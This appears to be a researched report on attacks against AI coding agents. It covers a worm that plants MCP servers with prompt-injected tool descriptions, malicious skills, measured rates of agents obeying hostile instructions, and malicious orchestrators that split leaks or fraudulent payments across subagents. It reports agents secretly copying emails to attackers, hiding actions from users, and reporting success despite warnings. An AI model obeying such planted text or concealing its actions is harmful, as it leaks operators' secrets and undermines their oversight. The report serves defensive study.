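In February 2026, researchers at the security company Socket found a worm, malware that spreads itself, in 19 npm packages whose names resembled those of popular tools. Three of the packages imitated Claude Code and one imitated OpenClaw. According to Socket's *SANDWORM_MODE*, the malicious code ran when a package was imported, as it did in syncagents.

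The worm sent cryptocurrency keys off the machine first, almost immediately. On a developer's computer, it then waited 48 to 96 hours before continuing, but on automated build servers, which may exist only for minutes, it continued at once. Next it searched for more secrets, used stolen npm and GitHub credentials to add itself to the victim's other packages and repositories, and targeted the AI assistants.

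The worm created a hidden folder in the home directory, with a name a developer might have chosen, and put an MCP server in it. It then added the server to the configuration files of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. The server offered three tools that supposedly indexed the project, checked code style and scanned dependencies. Each tool's description contained a prompt injection that directed the assistant to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, pass them to the tool as "context", and not mention this to the user. The server saved what it received for the worm to send out later.

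The worm also read the same files itself. Using the assistant as well probably helped, because the assistant could keep collecting credentials that the operator added later, and its file access would not look unusual, since assistants routinely read files. The trick may have failed in Claude Code, though, because Socket lists `~/.claude/settings.json` as the file the worm edited, whereas Anthropic's documentation lists `~/.claude.json` as the file for an operator's own MCP servers.

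Socket found a disabled routine for erasing the home directory and a mode for testing against a private registry, and concluded that the worm's author was still testing. npm removed the packages, and Cloudflare shut down the servers that collected the data. Neither Socket nor Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) gives a number of victims.

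Planted configuration is also hard to spot afterwards. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) describes an attempt to build detection rules for SANDWORM_MODE. The company investigated 14 behaviours, of which nine produced a usable signal and only two were distinctive enough for alerts to customers. The worm's activity looked much like that of coding assistants, which also write configuration files, start other programs and call outside services. Because the worm waits before acting, an organisation may no longer have its logs of the installation by then.

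### Why uninstalling leaves the changes in place

Uninstalling an npm package deletes its folder and removes it from the project's list of dependencies, but npm does not track files that an install script wrote elsewhere. npm also stopped running uninstall scripts in version 7, so even a well-meaning package cannot use one to remove those files. 0x2ai-demo4's CLAUDE.md and `.mcp.json` therefore stay in the project after the package is uninstalled. The permissions that claude-all-config loosened also stay in the home directory, and the operator no longer has the package on the machine to see where they came from.

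A removed package can also come back. Singh warns that deleting a project's folder of installed packages is not enough if the *lockfile*, which records the exact versions to install, still names the malicious one. The SANDWORM_MODE worm automated its return with Git hooks, scripts that Git runs at moments such as a commit. It installed them in existing repositories and in a template that Git copies into every new or cloned one. One hook added the worm's package to the list of dependencies whenever the developer committed a change to that list. Another sent out access tokens each time the developer uploaded code.

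Planted files in a project can also spread to other people once somebody commits them to a shared repository. Later relatives of the Shai-Hulud worm spread them this way deliberately. OpenSourceMalware found that one of these worms, Mini Shai-Hulud, writes a VS Code task into as many as fifty branches of each repository it can reach, and also adds a SessionStart hook for Claude Code. Backslash Security describes the same pair of files in a Shai-Hulud infection, in which the task starts the malware when somebody opens the repository in VS Code. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* lists seven configuration files, for tools including Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and npm, that the Miasma worm connected to a single malicious program.

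A colleague who downloads such a repository can run the malware without installing the original package. If it is their first interactive Claude Code session there, they see a dialog asking whether they trust the folder. A colleague who has worked on the project for months has probably answered it already.

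## How a skill's instructions turn an agent against its operator

A skill can do harm with text alone, whereas a package has to run its code before it can rewrite an agent's configuration. The text is enough because the harness loads it as guidance and the agent follows it with the operator's access.

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) tests agents with attacks of this kind. One is in a skill for organising Python projects. It is the seventh item in a list of working principles that also recommends writing tests early, and it looks like a data security procedure. An agent that follows it encrypts the user's documents, sends the passwords to an outside server and deletes the originals. This ransomware attack uses only a few lines of English and an ordinary upload command, so the package contains no malicious program.

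### Why models struggle to tell good instructions from bad

Most defences against prompt injection rely on a distinction between instructions and data. An email or a web page is data, so a command inside it is suspicious. Developers train models to give outside text less weight, mark that text with delimiters, or run detectors that look for commands in it. Schmotz and colleagues point out that these methods don't fit skills, because a skill file consists entirely of instructions. Finding an instruction there is not a sign of an attack, so the model has to work out whether the instruction is harmful.

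An instruction's wording often doesn't show whether it is malicious. Sharing a summary with the team is normal when the agent is editing internal documentation, but it is a leak when the agent has been working with credentials. A compulsory backup step like the one Zhao and colleagues describe is theft only if a stranger runs the server, and the model usually cannot find out who runs it. Operators also install skills to teach agents about unfamiliar systems and company procedures, so a rule the model has never seen before is not a warning sign.

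Honest publishers make the problem worse because they also put risky commands in SKILL.md. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, searched all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 for risky installation commands included by mistake, such as one that downloads a script and runs it without anyone reading it first. SKILL.md files contained 7 to 23 times as many of these as the installer scripts, where a conventional scan would look. A skill's installer does not run automatically, but the model may carry out a command that it reads in SKILL.md. An agent that rejected every skill with such a command would reject many harmless ones.

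### Hostile tool descriptions

MCP servers create the same problem earlier. When a harness connects to a server, it requests a list of the server's tools and adds their descriptions to the context window so that the model knows when to use them. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* explains that a hostile description can therefore influence the model before it calls any of the server's tools.

Trail of Bits' example is a tool that supposedly describes the user's workstation. Its description falsely claims that the machine runs an unusual operating system on which every command needs a certain prefix, and adds that there is no need to mention this to the user. The prefix would let every account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home directory. Claude Desktop and the other applications that the company tested added the prefix to commands run through other, legitimate tools.

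A permission prompt for each tool call gives little protection here, because the model doesn't need to call the hostile tool and the harness may never ask about it. The user instead sees a familiar tool with a slightly odd command, and people often use assistants for work they don't know well enough to spot the problem. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, and newer models may be harder to fool, but the hostile tool's description still enters their context before any prompt appears.

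### ClawHavoc: a false prerequisite

The best-documented campaign used a skill's text to get ordinary malware onto the operator's computer. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) describes an audit of the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, which the security company carried out with the help of an OpenClaw agent. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on the hub at the time, according to The Hacker News. The attack had four steps:

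1. The operator finds a useful-looking skill, such as solana-wallet-tracker or youtube-summarize-pro. The campaign had 111 skills for cryptocurrency users, 57 YouTube tools, 34 Polymarket bots and 28 "auto-updaters", with professional-looking documentation.
2. A "Prerequisites" section claims that the skill cannot work without a helper program. Windows users get a link to a password-protected archive on GitHub, and Mac users a link to a page with a command to paste into the terminal.
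3. The operator, or the agent, follows the instructions. The Mac command displays an innocent installer address while it fetches and starts a program from the attackers' server.
4. The program is an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, keys and wallet data and sends them to its controller. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions and SSH keys. The Windows archive contained a trojan that records keystrokes.

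In Koi's account, a person carries out the third step. Trend Micro examined 39 closely related skills and found that OpenClaw could do it too. The agent visited the linked site and read the installation instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 then recognised the trick and stopped, while GPT-4o, a much older model, either installed the program silently or kept asking the user to install it. Trend Micro doesn't report how many times it tried each model, so this shows only that both outcomes are possible.

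After the agent started the program, the attack still depended on the user. The program showed a fake dialog asking for the Mac's password, then asked for permission to control the Finder, which many OpenClaw users had probably already granted. Such a request is more convincing during a task the user has given a trusted assistant. The malware seems not to have been adapted much for its new victims. It ignored `.env` files, where developers often keep the keys for their AI services, and Trend Micro could not say why.

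Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill that posed as ClawHub's official command-line tool and showed 7,743 downloads, though anyone could inflate that figure at the time. ClawHub removed the skill on 3 February 2026, but later that day Snyk found a renamed copy, which had nearly 100 installations by the time Snyk published its warning. Both copies kept the malicious material on outside sites, so SKILL.md contained only links and instructions. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, then added a reporting feature that hides a skill after more than three users have flagged it, and ClawHub began its automated scans.

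Attackers kept using the trick after these measures. In a June 2026 report, Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes two skills for users of the trading site TradingView that one account published on 17 May. Both had the same false prerequisite, but it led to a new server and a different infostealer. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of them and reached no verdict on the other.

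### Data Thieves and Agent Hijackers

ClawHavoc was one campaign on one hub. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious skills more broadly in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected 98,380 skills from the marketplaces skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026. They first searched the skills' text and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that gathers access keys, and used a language model to look for manipulative instructions, which left 4,287 candidates.

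Many legitimate tools also read keys or contact servers, so the researchers then ran every candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 showed at least one suspicious behaviour. Two researchers reviewed each of them separately and confirmed 157 as malicious, counting a skill only when both judged it at least probably malicious. Most of the rest were legitimate tools for security testing or managing passwords. The marketplaces later removed all 157 malicious skills.

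Most of the confirmed skills either downloaded and ran a remote script or overrode the agent's existing instructions. Only eight did both, far fewer than chance would predict. Liu and colleagues call the 110 skills that used only the first technique "Data Thieves" and the 16 that used only the second "Agent Hijackers". Data Thieves typically also collected credentials and sent them out, while Agent Hijackers aimed more at controlling the agent than at bulk theft. The remaining 23 used neither technique. One skill outside both groups redirected every request meant for Claude through the attacker's server, and a different model answered.

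The Agent Hijackers are the clearest examples of text turning an agent against its operator. An email skill instructed the agent to blind-copy the attacker on outgoing messages without asking the user or mentioning it in conversation. A Slack skill prohibited the agent from using the tool for asking its operator questions. A third skill, called AI Truthfulness Enforcer, targeted people who were trying to be careful by posing as a safety measure and declaring its rules impossible to bypass.

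One publisher produced 85 (54%) of the 157 skills. Each impersonated a different brand, in fields from finance to healthcare, but all contained the same 26 lines of reassurance that credentials never left the user's control, and all installed software from the attacker's server. This publisher affects most of the study's averages. At least 75 of its skills must have been Data Thieves, so excluding it would leave at most 35 Data Thieves and 14 to 16 Agent Hijackers. Counting 85 near-copies as separate cases may also make the two types look more distinct than they are among independent attackers.

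The total of 157 is a minimum because each test run lasted only 60 seconds, and in a sample of the unconfirmed candidates, 93% contained triggers that had not fired in that time. The study probably undercounts Agent Hijackers in particular. Its monitors checked for stolen credentials, undocumented connections, hidden code and attempts to gain higher privileges, and a skill that only distorted an agent's advice would not have set off any of them.

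### How often agents obey

Several groups have measured how often models follow malicious instructions in skills. Schmotz and colleagues inserted such instructions into 23 skills and paired them with real tasks, 202 combinations in all. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each in its developer's own harness. Some instructions were harmful under any circumstances, such as an order to delete the whole file system. Whether the rest were harmful depended on context, as with the backup to an outside server.

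Without extra security guidance, agents followed the context-dependent lines in 41% of cases with Haiku 4.5 and 79% with Gemini 3 Flash, and in more than half with most other models. These rates overstate the failure, because an honest skill might contain the same line. A fairer test adds a rule to the agent's system prompt that forbids the action. Across GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 mini, such a rule cut the average rate from 47% to 26%. When the attacker could also add a sentence to the skill's description, which the model reads before the task begins, the average with the rule in place rose to 44%.

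The unambiguously harmful lines are the better guide to whether a model can spot an attack. The table shows how often agents carried them out, beside results from *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later test on newer models. *SkillHarm* used 687 attacks, some in text and some in scripts, and a program checked after each run whether the harm had occurred. The two tests used different attacks, so only figures within the same column are comparable.

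| Developer | Skill-Inject, plainly harmful lines | SkillHarm, text and scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 9%; Opus 4.5: 16%; Sonnet 4.5: 46% | Opus 4.7: 27%; Sonnet 4.6: 52% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 18%; GPT-5.2-Codex: 43%; GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini: 68% | GPT-5.5: 81%; GPT-5.4: 86% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 43%; Gemini 3 Flash: 62% | Gemini 3 Flash: 64% |
| Others | not tested | Kimi K2.6: 49%; GLM-5.2: 52%; Qwen-3.6 27B: 54% |

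Newer models did not do reliably better. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 explicitly refused in fewer than 5% of runs, against 38% for Opus 4.7. The results overstate even Opus 4.7's safety, because in many runs it never opened the poisoned file. When it did, the attack succeeded 41% of the time. Ning and colleagues conclude that agents may become more vulnerable as they get better at using skills, unless their safeguards improve as well. Opus 4.7 completed 61% of its tasks with clean skills but 48% with poisoned ones, apparently because it sometimes rejected the useful parts of a skill along with the suspicious ones. The other models' completion rates fell much less. In nearly half of the successful attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the operator would have had little reason to suspect anything.

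Both studies found that agents fall for malicious scripts more easily than malicious text. In Skill-Inject, moving the hostile action into a script raised the attack success rate from 54% to 72% for context-dependent attacks and from 54% to 63% for obvious ones. Agents often ran the script without reading it. Training a model to distrust text does little good when the text only asks it to run a helper program, as legitimate skills routinely do.

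The highest rates come from Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They had six language models wrap 471 real shell commands in 2,826 harmless-looking skills, usually as a compulsory preparatory step. Gemini CLI attempted the command in about 96% of runs and the coding agent Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. These figures count attempts, whereas SkillHarm counted actual damage. When the command sent data out, Qwen Code attempted it in only 39% of cases, against 96% for Gemini CLI.

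In October, *Poisoned Skills* (2026) reported that attacks using altered skill files succeeded 45% of the time on average, with a fivefold difference between the most and least vulnerable models. Disguising the hostile text worked no better than writing it in plain English. When an attack failed, the agent had seldom recognised it. Usually it overlooked the added step or mentioned it without acting on it, and it explicitly objected on safety grounds in only 2% of all runs.

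Every test starts with a malicious skill already installed, so these figures don't measure an operator's chance of being attacked. They also go out of date quickly, and developers have released newer models since the tests. But the differences between models have been large in every study, so choosing a model is a security decision for anyone who installs strangers' skills.

### Instructions against install-time code

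In November 2026 the security company Ox Security published *Plug and Pray*, a report on 542,207 software components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills that it analysed between July and October. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile tool descriptions), and 16% contained code that runs on installation or import. Among flagged skills, the shares were 26% and 0%. The magazine gives no comparable split for npm and PyPI.

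The zero reflects the format more than attackers' preferences, since installing a skill normally runs none of its code. The percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how common malicious ones are.

Ox also found that 44% of the skills contained instructions to send data out. That is a weaker sign, because a legitimate email or Slack skill has to send data. Its findings about MCP servers are more worrying. Ox could identify the source code's owner for only 70% of the servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, and 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else can check which code is running.

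### Ordinary malware or a new kind of payload

Some researchers see little new here. Koi calls skills "just software with a trust wrapper", and Trend Micro describes ClawHavoc as old malware delivered by another route. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) lists familiar package attacks that recur with agent tools, including lookalike names and names chosen to collide with those of legitimate tools. Snyk compares skill hubs to the early days of npm and PyPI, except that skills have far wider access to credentials and files.

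Others regard the instructions themselves as a new type of payload. Noma Security argues in a whitepaper that defenders can log what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what comes back, but the effect of a skill's text depends on the conversation around it. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), that effect "cannot be enumerated the way source code can". Liu and colleagues point out that 84% of the 632 flaws they labelled in their 157 skills were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in executable files.

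That last figure supports the second view less than it seems to. The most common flaw in the study was a command to download and run a remote script, which starts an ordinary malware infection even when the command appears in a Markdown file. Patterns that manipulate the agent made up 33% of the flaws.

One way to separate the two cases is to ask whether the attack would still work if a person read the file without an agent. ClawHavoc would, because a person can paste the command too. The two Polymarket skills in which Koi found a backdoor inside a working search function would too, because the backdoor is ordinary malicious code. The email skill would not, because no person who read its instructions would blind-copy a stranger on every message and keep quiet about it, though an agent might.

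By this test, most of the malicious skills researchers have confirmed are ordinary malware, and ordinary defences still help against them. macOS's security check rejected the Atomic Stealer file that Trend Micro examined, and antivirus software recognised it. But the count is biased, because an infostealer is much easier to confirm than a sentence that manipulates an agent's judgement. The distinction is also less clear in practice, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) has a separate category for skills that mix hostile code and hostile instructions.

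Two of the five skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub in the spring of 2026 had instructions as their main payload. The first, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and recommend them with links that earned the publisher a commission. By changing the list, the publisher could change the advice of every agent with the skill at any time. Paid referrals are common and often legal, but the operator of this agent believed the recommendations were impartial.

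The second, letssendit, recruited agents for a cryptocurrency scheme. Following its instructions, they pooled their operators' money in the publisher's wallet. The publisher bought a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents. When the token went on public sale, outside buyers could mistake the agents' activity for real demand, and the publisher could sell to them at a profit. Unit 42 does not say how many agents joined or how much anyone lost. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after the report.

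Neither skill needed to infect the operator's computer, so antivirus software there would have had nothing to find. To detect money-radar, somebody would have had to compare the agent's advice with an honest adviser's. A compromised orchestrator could give such instructions to several agents at once.

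## What a malicious orchestrator can do through its subagents

An orchestrator can divide a harmful goal among several subagents without telling any of them what the goal is. Each subagent does a small job that looks like ordinary work, and only the orchestrator combines the results. An operator who installs an orchestrator from a stranger therefore trusts the publisher with more than any single agent could do.

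### What an orchestrator controls

An orchestrator has four powers over its subagents:

1. It writes their tasks. A Claude Code subagent normally starts without the operator's conversation and works from a message that the main agent composes. According to Anthropic, this is true even if the operator picks the subagent by name.
2. It chooses their tools, models and permissions, within the harness's limits. In OpenClaw, for instance, the agent that starts a subagent can set its model and time limit.
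3. It passes results between them. A subagent usually reports only to the agent that started it, so its findings reach another subagent only if the orchestrator forwards them, in whatever wording it chooses.
4. It decides what the operator hears about the work.

An honest orchestrator needs all four powers, so a harness cannot simply remove them. The operator's main agent uses them if the orchestrator is only text, and the publisher's code uses them if it is a program.

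In Claude Code, a subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal directions, including mid-task changes of plan. However, a message does not count as the operator's approval and cannot change the subagent's permission settings, whoever sends it.

### What subagents inherit, and what the operator sees

By default, a subagent gets roughly the same access as the agent that started it. The table draws on Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, OpenAI's *Subagents* (for Codex), and OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* and *Sub-agents*.

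| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The main agent's, minus a few; background subagents lose more | The parent's MCP servers and skills, unless the subagent's definition changes them | The parent's, minus those for scheduling jobs, messaging other sessions and controlling OpenClaw itself |
| Permissions | The main session's mode, which a definition can change only in some cases | The parent's current sandbox and approval choices | The parent's restrictions, unless the operator makes an exception for a named agent |
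| What the definition or the caller can set | Prompt, tools, model, permission mode, hooks, MCP servers | Instructions, model, sandbox mode, MCP servers, skills | Target agent, model, time limit, compulsory sandbox |
| What the operator sees | The main agent's account of the result, and permission prompts that name the subagent | One combined answer, and approval requests labelled with their source | The parent agent's account, and a view-only transcript in a separate panel |

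These rules largely keep a subagent from getting more access than its session has. If a Claude Code session runs without permission prompts, its subagents do too, regardless of their definitions. If the session uses prompts, a definition can select a mode with fewer of them, such as auto mode, but since version 2.1.267 it cannot turn them off. Codex reapplies the operator's current choices to each new subagent, including `--yolo`, which turns off approvals and the sandbox.

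But the rules are written for sessions that the operator sets up, and an orchestrator program starts its own sessions and picks their permission mode. Anthropic warns users of its software development kit that subagents inherit the parent's mode if it is permissive, so one setting in the publisher's code can remove the permission prompts for every agent the program starts.

For security reasons, Claude Code ignores any hooks, MCP servers or permission mode in the definitions of subagents that come from a plugin. But the plugin can still ship hooks and MCP servers separately, and these apply to the whole session, so the restriction does little against a malicious plugin author.

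It also doesn't cover definitions in `~/.claude/agents`, the operator's personal folder, which an install script can write to. If the folder already exists, Claude Code detects a new file there within seconds and connects the MCP servers it defines without asking whether the operator trusts them. A file that uses the name Explore replaces the built-in subagent for searching code, so the operator could see a familiar name while a stranger's subagent reads the files. Codex has the same rule for its built-in agents.

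Subagents can have broader permissions than the documentation describes. Claude Code can run *dynamic workflows*, scripts that start and coordinate subagents and, according to Anthropic's *A harness for every task*, can choose which model each one uses. According to Anthropic's documentation, these subagents always ran in a mode that automatically approves file edits and a limited list of commands, whatever the session's mode. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* reports that they instead inherited the session's mode. That could be the mode with no permission prompts, so a company that allowed workflows because of the documented limit had allowed much more than it meant to. PromptArmor also notes that a malicious edit is hard to spot among the work of hundreds of subagents.

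Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, tested what can happen through inheritance after an attacker compromises one agent. They ran OpenClaw in a container with command-line access. In one test, they gave the main agent a rule to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". The main agent then started a subagent only to tell jokes about history. When the researchers typed "popcorn" to the subagent, it read out the file because it had received a copy of the main agent's conversation.

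Three more tests showed related problems:

- A subagent with an unrelated task obeyed instructions to make a disguised file executable, run it, and register it to start at every login.
- A subagent that reported the Bitcoin price shut down another that was tracking it, although the main agent had started both and neither had authority over the other.
- The main agent recorded a file as safe without noticing that a subagent had changed it in the meantime.

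Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors and every attack worked, which suggests that the cause lies in the framework. They report no success rates, so the tests don't show how often the attacks succeed. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each subagent from a narrow prompt, so a planted rule spreads only if the parent includes it in that prompt.

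OpenClaw has changed since these tests. Its current documentation describes subagents as isolated by default and lists tools that they always lose. The shell is not on that list, so a subagent asked to tell a joke can still run commands if its parent can, unless the operator restricts its tools. A malicious orchestrator benefits from this broad tool access but hardly needs subagents to receive a copy of the conversation, because it writes their tasks anyway.

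The operator sees little of this work without looking for it. ramimac.me lists subagents among the places where a skill can hide, since their tool calls don't appear in the main conversation. According to Anthropic, a dynamic workflow ends with one report instead of a turn-by-turn transcript. Claude Code does store each subagent's transcript for 30 days by default, which would help an investigator, but an orchestrator program with the operator's file access could delete it.

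Claude Code also scans a subagent's report before the main agent reads it, and flags text that imitates the harness's own messages or mentions settings that disable permission prompts. The scan doesn't judge whether the content is malicious. It is meant to protect the main agent from its subagents, so it doesn't help if the main agent is following a malicious publisher's instructions.

### A leak that neither subagent could commit alone

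Suppose a firm installs an orchestrator for handling invoices. It has two subagents. The reader can open the firm's files but has no network access, and the mailer can send email but cannot open files. The firm may have chosen this arrangement for safety, since neither subagent can leak a document alone. If the publisher is malicious, a leak could go like this:

1. A clerk asks the orchestrator to check the month's invoices and confirm receipt to each supplier.
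2. The orchestrator asks the reader for a table of suppliers, amounts and bank details, to reconcile the accounts. This is a normal accounting task, and the reader cannot send the table anywhere.
3. The orchestrator asks the mailer to send the confirmations, and also to send the table to the firm's outside accountant. The address belongs to the publisher. The mailer cannot open the firm's files to look up who the accountant is.
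4. The orchestrator tells the clerk that every supplier has received a confirmation, which is true.

If Pᵢ is the set of things that subagent i may do, then an orchestrator with n subagents can reach

P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

together with anything it may do itself. In the example, P₁ is {read files} and P₂ is {send email}. The leak requires both, so neither set is enough but their union is. The reader and the mailer are both confused deputies, and each misuses only half of the authority that the leak requires.

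Separating reading from sending still makes a leak harder when an outsider hides instructions in an invoice and hijacks the subagent that reads it, because that subagent can't send anything. It doesn't stop a malicious orchestrator, because all the information passes through the orchestrator.

The subagents' combined access also limits an orchestrator that has no access of its own, so it cannot get at a payroll folder that no subagent can open. But orchestrators often do have their own access. In Claude Code, the main agent that follows a text-only orchestrator normally has file and network tools, and an orchestrator that is a program runs under the operator's account and could read the invoices without any subagent. A permission prompt before each email would give the clerk a chance to notice the strange address, though the address would be easy to miss among dozens of supplier confirmations.

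The closest experiment to this example is in *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026), although its orchestrator was honest. The orchestrator directed a database agent, which answered questions about a firm's employees, and a notification agent, which sent email. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when working for a user with the right privileges.

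The attacker had no such privileges but could edit the department name in the public table, and put a prompt injection there. A privileged user then asked something harmless, such as which department Mark worked in. If the attack worked, the database agent read the injected text, fetched the numbers and got the orchestrator to have the notification agent email them to the attacker. The access control worked as designed at every step, because the request came from a user who was entitled to the data.

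Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in one version that used the database's exact structure and one that didn't. They combined these with five harmless questions and three database sizes and ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers reached the correct address. The table gives the average number of questions before one leak, as a range over the three database sizes.

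| Model (all agents) | Attacker knows the database's structure | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leak | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak |

According to Naik and colleagues, even the rate of one in 500 would lead to a leak within five days in a company of 100 people. This assumes each person asks one question a day, and every question comes from a privileged user and retrieves the poisoned record, so a leak would probably take longer at a real firm. All the models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them.

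The researchers also tested a mix of models, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini running the subagents. This system leaked once every 6 to 16 questions, depending on the version of the attack and the size of the database. The weaker database agent had paraphrased the attacker's instruction, and Sonnet 4 didn't recognise the threat in the new wording. The same thing could happen in the other direction, because a malicious orchestrator words every request itself and its subagents never see the original purpose.

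### A payment without authorisation

The leak combined two permissions, but an unauthorised payment needs only one, which the paying subagent already has. The orchestrator gives the subagent a false reason to use it.

Suppose the invoice orchestrator has two more subagents. The checker compares invoices with purchase orders, and the payer makes bank transfers only for invoices that have passed the check. The orchestrator asks the checker whether a €4,200 invoice from a regular supplier matches an order, and the checker confirms that it does. The orchestrator then tells the payer that the invoice has passed, but gives the publisher's account number instead of the supplier's. The checker approved a genuine invoice without seeing the account number, so the payer received an approved invoice for a plausible amount.

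To prevent fraud, companies have one person approve a payment and another make it, which works partly because the person who pays can call the person who approved. Subagents often cannot check with each other this way. In the system that Naik and colleagues tested, each subagent worked without knowing that the others existed. If the subagent making the payment looked up the approval and the account number in the firm's own accounting system, the orchestrator's false claim would fail, which is a reason to keep those records out of the orchestrator's reach.

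A person might have to approve the transfer, but the approval screen can mislead too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a screen that shows one agent's general intention but hides a second agent's call to a payment service. The paper's list of threats came largely from prompting a language model, and an expert checked the results, so this is a plausible design flaw and not a reported incident. Claude Code's prompts do name the subagent that is asking, but the operator still has to notice that the account number is wrong.

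Experiments show that a false status message can be enough to trigger a dangerous action. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. As in OMNI-LEAK, all the agents were honest and the attacker controlled only content they read.

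In the simplest version, the user asks to see a file. It contains a fake security error, in which the attacker claims that the user has no permission to view the file and must run it as a program to get a key. The file-reading agent passes this on as if it were an ordinary error. To complete the task, the orchestrator tells the code-executing agent to run the file. The code opens a *reverse shell*, a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the user's machine.

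The main test used a web page that led the agents to download such a file. Each pairing of a model with an orchestrator design had 60 runs, covering two wordings of the user's request and three fake errors. Averaged over the models, the malicious code ran in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the framework and the design. GPT-4o mini ran it every time in one AutoGen setup. Older prompt injections, which openly tell the model to abandon its task, succeeded in at most 1% of runs.

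The difference suggests that the agents were fairly good at recognising hostile commands but poor at questioning reports from their own system. A malicious orchestrator can write a false report itself, whereas the outsider in Triedman and colleagues' attack had to get one into the system through a web page.

### When a subagent refuses

A subagent that recognises a harmful request may refuse it, but such refusals did not reliably protect the user in Triedman and colleagues' tests. When asked directly to run the malicious code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. In the web page attack, the same model ran the code in 58% to 90% of cases, because no agent was asked directly to run malicious code.

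In several runs an agent recognised the danger. A coding agent in AutoGen refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, with a comment warning that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several CrewAI runs the coding agent recognised the reverse shell and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the program. Triedman and colleagues don't count how often this happened. These orchestrators were only trying to complete the user's task. A malicious one could look for a way around a refusal.

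The harness makes that fairly easy. Claude Code does not limit the total number of subagents in a session, and each is a new instance, normally with a fresh context that has no record of the refusal. The orchestrator can also try another model, since the model it names at launch overrides the one in the subagent's definition, unless the operator has set one model for all subagents.

The subagent has hardly any way to warn the operator. Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user questions from all subagents except forks, which are copies of the main agent that include its whole conversation. OpenClaw's ordinary background subagents cannot send messages to users. A subagent can include a warning in its report to the orchestrator, but the orchestrator may leave it out of its own report to the operator.

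Even honest orchestrators often override a subagent's objection. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator could consult four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal. The tasks included poisoned skills and hostile web pages. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so it had to authorise a subagent to make each change. The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in up to three harnesses each, totalling 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

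When another subagent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator still acted on the harmful one's advice in 72% of cases on average (range 48% to 100%). These cases are probably a small part of the benchmark, since Mao and colleagues list only 760 runs, under 3% of the total, in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. In most tasks, the orchestrator received no contradicting evidence.

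In the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness, Mao and colleagues examined tasks where the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one of them recommended something dangerous. A safer answer was available in 84% of these tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. The harm spread in 13% of tasks when the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 57% when it changed course afterwards.

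Labels influenced which subagents the orchestrator listened to. A subagent's label could show whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. When the researchers reversed these family labels, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the harmful subagent's answer rose from 26% to 75%. Hiding the labels reduced most kinds of failure. Proving that the labels were genuine did not help, and in the OpenCode tests with the model MiniMax M3 it raised the researchers' score for final harm from 17.6 to 24.1. A verified label identifies the model a subagent runs on but not the goal it was given.

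Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored all the runs, so the exact percentages depend partly on its judgement. On a sample of 96 runs, its scores for final harm and for orchestrators ignoring contradictions agreed reasonably well with those of human experts.

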